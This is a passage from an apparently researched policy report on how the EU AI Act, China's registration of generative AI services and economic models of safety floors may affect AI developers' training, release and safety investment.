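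The threshold may also change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study written for the Commission, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold regularly. It describes training compute as the best available proxy for capability before release, partly because developers can estimate it in advance, but also finds that the link between compute and capability has weakened as new techniques improve models in other ways. A threshold that rises with the largest models would spare developers that stay well behind them. It would also make a developer's duties depend on how much training compute its rivals use, which is harder to plan for than a fixed number.

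The open-source exemption can influence which licence a developer chooses. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, and let people use, modify and distribute the model free of charge. The developer then does not have to prepare two sets of documents or, if it is based outside the EU, pay for a European representative. A company that expects to earn millions from a model is unlikely to give up that income to avoid paperwork. But a university group that already plans to publish its model has a reason to choose a fully open licence over one that, for example, forbids commercial use.

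Crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold also adds more duties for an open-source developer than for a closed one. A closed developer already has to write the basic documentation, so it adds only the systemic-risk duties, while an open-source developer loses its exemption and takes on both. If the Act discourages any large models, they are likely to be ones that developers planned to release openly, as with the American release reports.

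### How many models cross the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites figures showing that, by April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations in training and two had used more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning projected how much compute the world would have for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from the likely size of the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

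| Training compute | Count in spring 2025 | Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | Epoch AI, central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 | At least 324 | – | – |
| Above 10^25 | About 30 | 103 to 306, median 165 | – |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 45 to 148, median 81 | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by the start of 2030 |

The count for 10^23 comes from Epoch AI, and the ranges in the table are 90 per cent intervals. Epoch AI's central forecast is faster, reaching 80 models above 10^26 by 2028, while Kumar and Manning's median reaches 81 only at the end of that year. Epoch AI also counts more strictly, leaving out non-notable models and treating all versions built on one training run as a single model. Both forecasts started from only a couple of models above 10^26, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's scenarios for the start of 2027 range from 10 to 80 models, and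 a count this winter would narrow that range considerably.

On either forecast, a threshold that once covered only a handful of leading developers will soon cover many ordinary ones. Training Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations. If the largest training run has since grown 4.6-fold a year, the trend that Epoch AI extrapolated, it is now nearly 500 times the EU threshold of 10^25. Only companies that would otherwise choose a training run close to that size might still adjust to the threshold, and their models are far from the most powerful.

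Neither forecast tests for bunching. Epoch AI leaves out any effect of regulation. Kumar and Manning note that the rules could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, which would make their forecast too high. A test would compare the number of models just below 10^25 FLOP with the number expected if training compute varied smoothly across models, much as economists have done for French firms near 50 employees.

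Outside researchers would struggle to do this for AI models. Of the 70 notable new models that Epoch AI recorded for 2023, 26 had no compute estimate, and developers have since become more secretive. Many of the other figures are estimates, and if an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that appears to be just below the threshold may be above it. The AI Office is in a better position, because the technical documentation it can request must include the computing resources used for training. It could collect the figures for models on both sides of the threshold and publish the distribution without naming companies. It would still have to trust the developers' numbers. An open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

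### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

Public model pages are another place to look for a response. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for references to the Act. They collected every public model, dataset and application created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the fines became possible. The data included over four million repository cards (pages where owners describe their uploads), more than a million discussions and over 70 million records of changes.

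An automatic search for the Act's names, abbreviation and number found about 3,300 matches. Two people independently classified each match and agreed in 96 per cent of cases. More than half of the matches were irrelevant or not in English, many because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. Removing these left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 changes. About one card in 3,000 mentioned the Act.

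Four-fifths of those cards contained a statement, often only a sentence or two long, about compliance or who was responsible for it. Some owners said they complied, while others passed the responsibility to users. In nine cards, the owners claimed that all or part of the Act did not apply. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because it had used fewer than 10^23 operations, treating the Commission's indicative figure as a legal limit. That owner clearly knew about the figure, but the card does not show whether it influenced the model's size.

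The Act may have had effects that do not appear in the other four million cards. Most of what people upload to Hugging Face is not a new general-purpose model, so Article 53 imposes no duties on the people who upload it. Developers that do have duties often fulfil them elsewhere. AIAL found the summaries of Google, Anthropic and Mistral on separate web pages, and OpenAI's in a general help article. Developers give the technical documentation to authorities on request and do not have to publish it. A developer could also remove copyrighted books from its training data because of the Act without mentioning the Act anywhere.

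A search of published pages also can't detect the response most important to this question, which is a company cancelling a model or never uploading it, because that leaves no card to search. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that silence does not imply non-compliance, and they looked at one moment rather than comparing developers' behaviour before and after the duties began. Their study is good evidence that few owners discuss the Act in public, but it provides little evidence about what they build.

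### Start-ups, medical devices and patents

Research on the Act's economic effects has mostly examined its announcement. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than four years before the duties on general-purpose models applied, so a study with data up to 2023 can detect only responses to expected rules. Companies may well respond before rules apply, particularly if they need investors who look several years ahead.

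The evidence of harm to start-ups comes from a student thesis covering over 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in a group affected by a rule with changes in an unaffected group. The number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the United States after April 2021. The sample is large and the result held up in several checks, but a thesis has not had the scrutiny of a journal article. Any other change that affected only one of the two places could also distort the comparison. For example, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off an investment boom centred on the United States, which could have produced the same gap without any European law. The finding justifies repeating the study with later data, but it is a weak basis for estimating the Act's effect on start-ups.

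Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, found little change for medical devices. Over a six-year period, they compared AI device approvals, new patent filings and venture capital for health-related AI companies before and after the Act was announced. None of the data sources showed a sustained, statistically significant change, except that OECD data showed a difference in averages between EU and other countries. This is only mildly reassuring, because a device approved in 2022 was probably in development before the Act was proposed, and the high-risk duties whose costs worry manufacturers will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

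Patent data provide evidence against the thesis. Tomić and Dragičević (2026) counted applications at the European Patent Office for core AI techniques in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* Applications from the EU were 97.9 per cent higher in 2021 than their average for 2016 to 2020, compared with 78.6 per cent for the United States and 102.3 per cent for the rest of the world. They conclude that EU regulation has not suppressed innovation, and that it encouraged it when combined with industrial policy.

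The AI figures don't justify as strong a conclusion. They include only one year after the proposal, and many of the inventions in that year's applications must predate it. The EU was also spending heavily on computer chips and digital research at the time. Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before 2021. The EU did slightly better than the mix, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An early collapse in European AI patenting looks unlikely on this evidence, but a small effect in either direction remains possible.

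### Venture investment after the GDPR

Better measurements exist for an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which sets strict conditions on how companies collect, process and store personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used deals from 2014 to 2019 to study its effect on the money young companies raise in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*

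The study adds a further comparison to difference-in-differences. In an invented example, American investors' deals fall by 30 per cent in data-heavy European industries and by 5 per cent in the same industries in the United States. The 25-point gap might reflect the GDPR or a general loss of interest in Europe. If the gap is only 5 points in industries that use little personal data, a general loss of interest explains about 5 of the 25 points, and the other 20 are more plausibly due to the law. The study's actual estimate was a relative decline of 19.2 per cent in funding rounds that had American investors and no European ones, in the European industries most exposed to the GDPR.

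Much of the change was in who invested and how. Established American investors less often led a group of investors or invested alone, and the lead investors in completed deals were closer to the companies they funded. An earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), covered 97,717 deals and estimated that American investment in the EU fell by about $1.6 billion a year. Companies raising money for the first time suffered more than those that had done so before. American investors more often joined deals alongside Europeans, which let them share the risk and draw on local legal knowledge. The decline eased over time, and European investors' deals showed no statistically significant fall. Two of the researchers acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

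Here the wealth channel affects companies that depend on outside money, and the risk channel affects their investors. Large AI developers can raise capital almost anywhere, so the result applies mainly to European start-ups. The result also suggests that an early estimate of the AI Act's effect on investment could overstate the lasting effect, because investors may adapt as they did to the GDPR.

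The GDPR, however, is less neutral than the AI Act's documentation duties. It restricts the use of personal data, an input to many products, whereas most of Article 53 only requires developers to describe what they did. A company that wants to use more personal data may need more consent, more safeguards or a different design, so it faces a marginal cost as well as a fixed one. The 19.2 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast for the AI Act, and documentation alone would probably have a smaller effect. The Act's closest parallel to the GDPR is the required copyright policy, which can also limit the data a developer may use.

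### Releases delayed or withheld in Europe

Technology companies have blamed EU regulation for keeping products from Europeans. Tomić and Dragičević give Meta and Apple as examples from 2024. Meta declined to offer its forthcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with regulators was about training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

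These cases show that companies sometimes change where they release a product because of regulation, but neither company cited a documentation duty, and both decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. A company's public explanation also warrants some caution, because a firm that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay that also has technical or commercial causes.

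The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 gave the AI Act as one reason for officially deprecating both models. In a Hugging Face discussion that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected, they explained that they wanted to tidy up their range of models and "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act". They retired the models altogether, so the decision was not limited to Europe. But both models dated from 2022 and had newer successors, so even a modest amount of paperwork could have outweighed the value of keeping them.

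## China's registration of generative AI services before public release

In China, a company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public, and officials can withhold registration until the model satisfies them. A developer in California, by contrast, can launch a new model on the day it publishes the required report. China's requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

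China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translation in AGORA) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They include services sold through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A draft from April 2023 required the assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording is narrower, but Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that in practice the duty applies to all public-facing AI services.

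### How a company registers a service

Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reconstructs the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. A company usually begins with an algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. A public generative AI service then also needs a large-model filing, which is much harder and goes through the CAC's provincial office.

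For the large-model filing, the company submits a safety self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or forward the documents to Beijing, and practice may vary by province.

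The benchmark is a national standard in force since November 2025. According to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026), a company should write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. The questions cover 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing intellectual property, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31.

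Two more sets of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses to answer. The first contains questions it should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. Under an earlier version of the requirements, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first set and at most 5 per cent of a sample from the second, so a developer couldn't pass by making its model refuse every political question.

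Companies that build on an already registered model have an easier route. According to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), they register the application with the local CAC office, which normally does not review the underlying model's training again. They still need their own content controls.

Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a Chinese legal guide, says that writing prompts for a registered model or connecting it to a company's documents usually leaves the model's registration status unchanged, but that a company running an unregistered open-source model on its own servers for the public generally needs the full filing. Substantial retraining of a registered model can also require a full filing, but no public rule specifies how much.

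### Why the registration works as a licence

Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this system registration or licensing. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang stressed that many companies merely had to register their security assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators ran the process like a licensing regime by withholding acceptance. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. A public generative AI service has to wait for acceptance before it launches, whereas China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms allowed companies to file up to ten working days after launch.

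One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and reapply. But the company can't legally launch while it is reapplying, so the delay has the same effect as a refusal for as long as it lasts. According to Pi and colleagues, penalties for operating without registration range from forced removal and fines to criminal liability in extreme cases. Some app stores also require a registration number before they list an app.

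China's registration requirement affects developers' incentives by creating risk as well as compliance work. A developer pays for training before it knows when it can start selling or how many rounds of changes officials will want.

The CAC made missing registrations a priority of an enforcement campaign that began in April 2026, which suggests that many companies had launched services without registering. Mondaq's guide reports that the campaign's first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, but that total includes products with other violations.

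### The research exemption and the content rules

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under the measures. The rules are formally neutral towards capability research but not towards deployment. Like the release reports required by US state law, they apply when a model reaches outsiders, but they affect the launch much more.

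The exemption probably explains why some models are missing from the register. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45 per cent had registered. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise notes that the institutions may never have meant to put them online.

The regime is not neutral about content, since Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits, among other things, content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observes that China's measures mainly address content and security harms, not catastrophic risks. A model much better at mathematics faces the same minimum number of test questions and 90 per cent pass mark as a weaker one.

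The content rules also affect research at laboratories that want to sell their models. Under the national standard, a service provider must sample each source of training data before and after collecting it, and may not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or "unhealthy". A developer can't easily undo its choice of data after training, so it has to make that choice while the project still counts as exempt research. Each additional source requires more checking, so compliance is partly a marginal cost. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

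### Numbers, waiting times and costs

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had registered, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The table combines these figures with earlier official counts from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*

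| Date | Services filed | Applications on registered models |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2023 figure is the 2024 total minus the services added in 2024. The CAC accepted about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to simplify filing and reduce companies' costs. The increase could be a result of that promise or of more companies applying. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies are waiting or have given up.

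Waiting times are poorly documented. *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, by AppInChina, a consultancy that advises foreign companies, gives a total of 40 working days, or about eight weeks, for the simpler algorithm filing. The large-model filing has no comparable figure, and Bit Wise warns that some companies may spend a long time without making progress.

Pi and colleagues found that DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous. The entry may have covered an earlier product, so this doesn't mean that approval took seven months. Updating a registered service may be quicker than registering a new one. The national standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an important update, and companies have ten working days to report changes to the information they filed.

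Much of the cost of registration is fixed for each service. A company needs test questions, a library of at least 10,000 keywords updated weekly, and monitoring staff, though the number of staff has to grow with the service. Reliable estimates of the total cost are hard to find. At least one city, Shenzhen, offers companies up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. For a small product, that could exceed the cost of the paperwork, so some of the growth in China's registers may reflect local subsidies.

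### Launch dates and product design

In July 2026, Apple received permission to offer its Apple Intelligence features on iPhones in China, and in November it registered them for tablets and laptops, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026). Alibaba, whose Qwen model will power some of the features, said they would reach users in December. The features reached European iPhones more than a year and a half earlier.

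Registration can't account for the whole delay. About five months separate the iPhone approval from the planned launch, and Apple also had to prepare a different product, using a language model it trained for China with Alibaba's support. The case shows that even one of the world's richest companies needed permission to launch, but not how much earlier Apple would otherwise have been ready.

More companies are building on registered models. The number of registered applications more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while the number of filed services rose by two-thirds. Registering an application is easier than filing a service, which gives companies a reason to use someone else's registered model instead of training or hosting their own. Paying for access is also much cheaper than training a model. The counts don't show how much each reason contributed, and the CAC's 2026 campaign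 may have pushed existing applications to register.

Sabio advises foreign companies to plan for registration from the start, because it can affect which model they choose, where they host it and when they launch. He works for a consultancy that helps companies enter China, so his advice is good evidence of what the procedure involves but weaker evidence of how often it changes a product.

There is even less evidence that registration pushes companies toward business-only or overseas launches. Bit Wise suggested only that companies might sell to businesses instead of consumers, or launch abroad while they wait. Selling only to businesses may not avoid the filing, because the measures cover APIs and industry insiders said officials sometimes included enterprise products. Chinese developers are increasingly looking for customers abroad, but they would have reason to do so without registration,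 since foreign customers bring in revenue.

### Open-weight models and Chinese capability

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes how Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have become important suppliers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for others to download and run. On a plain reading of the 2023 measures, publishing parameters is not in itself a service that generates content, but the company that later runs the model for the mainland public has to register.

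Open release could therefore let a laboratory reach users worldwide before the CAC has approved its chatbot. There is no direct evidence, however, that registration motivated Chinese laboratories to release models openly. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives a commercial explanation: companies that trailed the American leaders gave up revenue to win trust and users around the world.

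A newer Chinese rule does target capability. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed requiring licences to export the core technology, including the weights, of some models. The draft covers models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. A temporary duty to register such exports began the same day. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week, according to a state-linked account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). ChinaTalk expects some developers to rush to release large models before the rule becomes final or to design models just below 2 trillion parameters. Any such effects would come from the export rule, not from the registration of public services.

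Developments since 2023 make it hard to argue that registration has severely held back Chinese AI. The Business Times reports that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing the gap with American leaders in 2026, after three years under the measures. Deployment has also grown. China had more than 700 million generative AI users in June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026).

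Registration could still have had a moderate effect, because other forces have been strong enough to hide one. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs behind released Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in the American state laws. That shortage limits training much more directly than a filing due at launch, so it would be a mistake to blame registration for the remaining gap.

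Investment and subsidies have worked against any slowdown from registration. The developer Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) in a single share sale in July 2026, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) offers companies vouchers to help pay for rented computing power, AI model use and training data. Chinese models might have improved faster without registration, but we can't tell from their progress because so much new funding arrived at the same time.

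The growth of open-weight models is better evidence about the research exemption than about the licence. It is what one would expect if a rule on public services left laboratories free to train and publish models, but it is little help in assessing how many chatbots launched late or never launched. Researchers could measure the delay by taking models whose weights were released on a known date and recording how much later each developer registered its own service in China. This gap would be an upper estimate of the time lost to registration for those models, because some developers would have waited for commercial reasons.

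## What economic models and a survey experiment predict for AI developers

We can't tell from public records in California, Europe and China what developers would have done without the new rules. Some researchers have instead built mathematical models of how profit-seeking companies would respond to regulation, and others have told managers about a law and asked what they would do. The two models described here study safety floors, which are minimum levels of safety a product must reach, and neither includes a reporting duty. They still show how a rule for one company can change what its suppliers do.

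### When a weak safety floor lowers safety

For many AI products, a provider builds a general-purpose model and a downstream firm adapts it for a specific use, such as a chatbot for hospital patients. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled one such pair of companies. The government first sets a minimum safety level for the provider, the downstream firm, both or neither. The two companies then agree how to divide the revenue. Next, the provider builds the model and chooses how safe to make it, and the downstream firm decides whether to make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product. Either company can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything, but a company that stays must meet any minimum set for it.

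In a simple version, revenue equals the final level of safety, s, and the companies split it equally. The provider brings safety from zero to p, which costs it p². The downstream firm brings it from p to s, which costs (s − p)². The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. The profits are

provider: s/2 − p²

downstream firm: s/2 − (s − p)².

The downstream firm moves last. One more unit of safety earns it 1/2 and costs it 2(s − p), so it stops after adding 0.25, however much the provider has added. The provider can foresee that each unit it adds will therefore raise final safety by one unit, so it also stops at 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of about 0.188.

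Now the government requires the downstream firm, but not the provider, to reach 0.49, just below the product's existing level of 0.50. If the provider did no safety work, the downstream firm would add only 0.25 without this floor. With the floor, it must do all the work up to 0.49, at a cost of 0.240. Its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The provider also receives 0.245 and spends nothing, which beats its earlier profit of 0.188. It stops investing in safety, and the final level falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

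A lower floor can reduce safety even more. The provider gains from doing nothing on safety whenever half the floor exceeds 0.188, so every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the system less safe. A floor just above 0.375 cuts safety by a quarter. Below 0.375, the floor has no effect because the provider would lose too much revenue by neglecting safety. The table applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to several rules, keeping the equal split.

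| Rule | Safety after the provider's work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream floor of 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream floor of 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Downstream floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream floor of 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider floor of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
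| Provider floor of 0.50 and downstream floor of 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict minimum safety standard for the downstream firm raises safety, but the provider takes all the profit and does just enough safety work to keep its customer from quitting. Such a provider would have a good reason to lobby for rules that apply only to its customers.

In this version, a floor on the provider alone does not backfire, because the downstream firm still adds its usual 0.25. Floors on both companies can leave both better off, a result they could not have reached through a promise alone. Once the provider had brought safety to 0.50, the downstream firm would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, but 0.250 by keeping its promise to add 0.50. The provider would foresee this and refuse to go first. The rule makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

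Laufer and colleagues proved that for any fixed division of the revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak floor will backfire if it applies only to the downstream firm. The range of harmful floors shrinks as the provider's share falls. If the provider received a fifth of the revenue in this example, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 would backfire. The downstream firm might demand a larger share once it knew about the floor, but some weak floors still backfired when the researchers simulated several standard forms of bargaining.

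In one set of simulations where the companies could invest in performance as well as safety, a safety floor on the downstream firm alone led the provider to invest only in performance and leave safety to its customer. A rule for AI products could therefore shift the efforts of the underlying models' developers towards capability, even if the rule doesn't apply to them.

Among the AI rules now in force, China's content standard comes closest to a floor on the downstream firm. It binds the company that runs an open-weight model for the public, not the laboratory that published the weights. But a laboratory that gives its weights away usually gets no share of that company's revenue. In the economic model, such a laboratory has no reason to invest in safety even without a rule, so a weak floor cannot reduce its investment.

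### Competing firms and later bargaining

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with a different model. In the model, one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. These accidents lead to fines or damage the firms' reputations.

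The provider moves first and decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee for using the model. Next, the firms decide how much safety data to add themselves, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data helps a firm less than its own data does. The cost of accidents starts at b and falls as data accumulates, at a speed set by β. The rest of the cost, a, does not depend on safety data.

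Each extra example costs a firm the same amount to collect, but reduces accidents by less than the one before. A firm therefore has a target for total safety data and collects whatever the provider's data doesn't cover. Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider collects 1,600 examples, they are worth 40 of the firm's own, so the firm adds 60. If the provider collects 400, they are worth 20, so the firm adds 80. A floor of 90 changes nothing, because the firm would have reached 100 anyway. Under a floor of 120, the firm adds 80 to the provider's 40, and the provider has no reason to cut back.

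Tsoy found that, in this model, floors on either the firms or the provider never lower safety investment. Floors that are too strict can still do harm. Firms may decide that a chatbot is no longer worth the cost of making it safe enough, which slows adoption. A strict floor on the provider can drive it out of the market.

The provider may also invest too little in safety without a rule. Its safety work benefits every customer, but bargaining gives it only part of that benefit. The firms would gain collectively by paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately and no one arranges the payment. A moderate floor on the provider can therefore raise the industry's total profit, as long as the firms are also doing some safety work. In both models, a well-chosen floor that covers the provider can raise the companies' profits and make their products safer.

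### Why only one model backfires

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' assumption of squared costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Two of these assumptions seem to matter most.

The first difference between the models is how the downstream firm reacts when the provider neglects safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream firm adds only 0.25 to safety, so the provider ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A safety floor removes that penalty by forcing the downstream firm to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, the downstream firm makes up the difference even without a floor, so a floor below its target gives the provider no new opportunity to profit from neglecting safety.

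The two economic models also differ in when the companies settle the price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree how to divide the revenue before the provider does its work, so the provider keeps its share even if it leaves all the safety work to its customer. In Tsoy's, they negotiate after the provider has invested. Firms that face a larger bill for safety data will pay less for the AI model, so neglecting safety costs the provider money.

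Later bargaining is enough to remove the backfire from the worked example. Suppose the companies agree a flat fee after the provider has invested, and the fee splits the remaining gain equally. The provider still brings safety to 0.25. The downstream firm now keeps all the revenue from further improvements, so it adds 0.50, bringing final safety to 0.75. If the government then sets a floor of 0.74, doing nothing would cut the provider's profit from 0.188 to 0.096, because the downstream firm would have so little left to share. The provider therefore still brings safety to 0.25.

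A company that trains a model and then sells access to it looks more like Tsoy's provider, while a partnership that fixes revenue shares before development begins looks more like the one Laufer and colleagues describe. Selling access to a finished model is the more familiar arrangement, so a backfire is probably a risk for particular contracts rather than a general feature of the AI market. This is less certain if repairing an unsafe model becomes steadily more expensive for downstream firms, because they will then not fully replace the work a provider skips.

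Tsoy's reassuring result is also limited to a model with similar firms, perfect enforcement and an AI product that doesn't drive any competitor out of business. The model covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophic risks, the main concern of the American state laws. Tsoy suggests, however, that rival providers or open-weight alternatives would mostly lower fees without changing the result for safety.

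### Charges per token and flat charges

Tsoy compares two ways of paying for a model. Under a token-based fee, a firm pays for each token, the small piece of text that providers usually use to measure usage. Under a subscription, it pays a flat fee plus the cost of running the model, without a markup. The token-based fee is like a marginal cost, and the flat fee is like a fixed cost.

A hypothetical travel agency can sell q bookings at a price of 100 − q, and each booking costs it 20. It makes the most profit at 40 bookings, earning 1,600. If the provider charges 10 per booking for the chatbot, each booking costs the agency 30. The agency then sells 35, an eighth fewer, and earns 1,225, while the provider collects 350. If the provider charged a flat fee of 350 instead, it would collect the same amount, but the agency would still sell 40 bookings and would keep 1,250, more than under the per-booking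 fee. Customers would be better off too.

In Tsoy's model, the provider also invests at least as much in safety under subscriptions as under token-based fees. A token-based fee raises a firm's cost of serving each customer, which puts it at a disadvantage against its rivals. The firm therefore resists the fee more strongly than a flat payment of the same size, and the provider gets less in return for making the model safer.

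Government charges work the same way. A yearly registration fee acts like a subscription, while a duty to check or record every conversation acts like a per-token fee and gives companies a reason to serve fewer users.

### What follows for reporting duties

Neither model includes a reporting duty, so predicting the effect of one requires an assumption about what the report does. One possibility is that it only adds a fixed cost. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a report that costs the downstream firm 0.1 lowers its profit from 0.188 to 0.088, but the firm still adds 0.25 to safety, so the final level stays at 0.50. If the report costs more than 0.188, the firm will quit unless the provider does more of the safety work or accepts a smaller share of the revenue.

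In Tsoy's model, an AI provider and a firm that uses its AI can share the cost of complying with a rule, whichever of them the law names. Suppose every firm that uses AI must write a report that costs $10,000. If the provider and the firm have equal bargaining power and use a subscription, the fee falls by $5,000 because the report reduces the gain they divide. The provider's safety investment does not change. If the provider had to write a report regardless of how many customers it had, the fee would stay the same and the provider would pay the full cost.

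A reporting duty that only adds a fixed cost can't produce the backfire either. Under a weak safety floor, the provider cuts its safety work because it knows the downstream firm must make up for the cut, but a reporting duty doesn't require the downstream firm to do that.

A report could instead make safety more visible. Both models assume that customers or firms respond to a product's actual safety, but in practice they may notice only some of the difference between a careful developer and a careless one. If a report doubled what customers would pay for each unit of safety in Laufer and colleagues' example, both companies would double their safety work and the final safety level would rise from 0.50 to 1. In Tsoy's model, publicity might make each accident cost a firm more. If that cost doubled and β were 1, the firm's target for safety data would rise by about 41 per cent.

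This depends on whether buyers care about the risk. A hospital will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, because wrong answers hurt its patients and its reputation. It has much less reason to pay extra for one that is harder to misuse in a cyberattack on someone else. Publicity about that kind of risk would have to influence developers through investors, employees, courts or politicians, and neither economic model includes them.

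It also matters who receives the report. In Tsoy's model, a provider earns more from a safer AI model only because firms know how safe it is when they negotiate. The EU AI Act requires providers to inform companies that build on their models, which could help those companies learn this, whereas a confidential report to a regulator would not. The American duty to follow a published framework goes a little further and resembles a floor that developers set for themselves. A provider could use it to make a credible promise to its customers, but the fines are small, so the promise is weaker than the binding floors in Laufer and colleagues' model.

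### What managers said they would do

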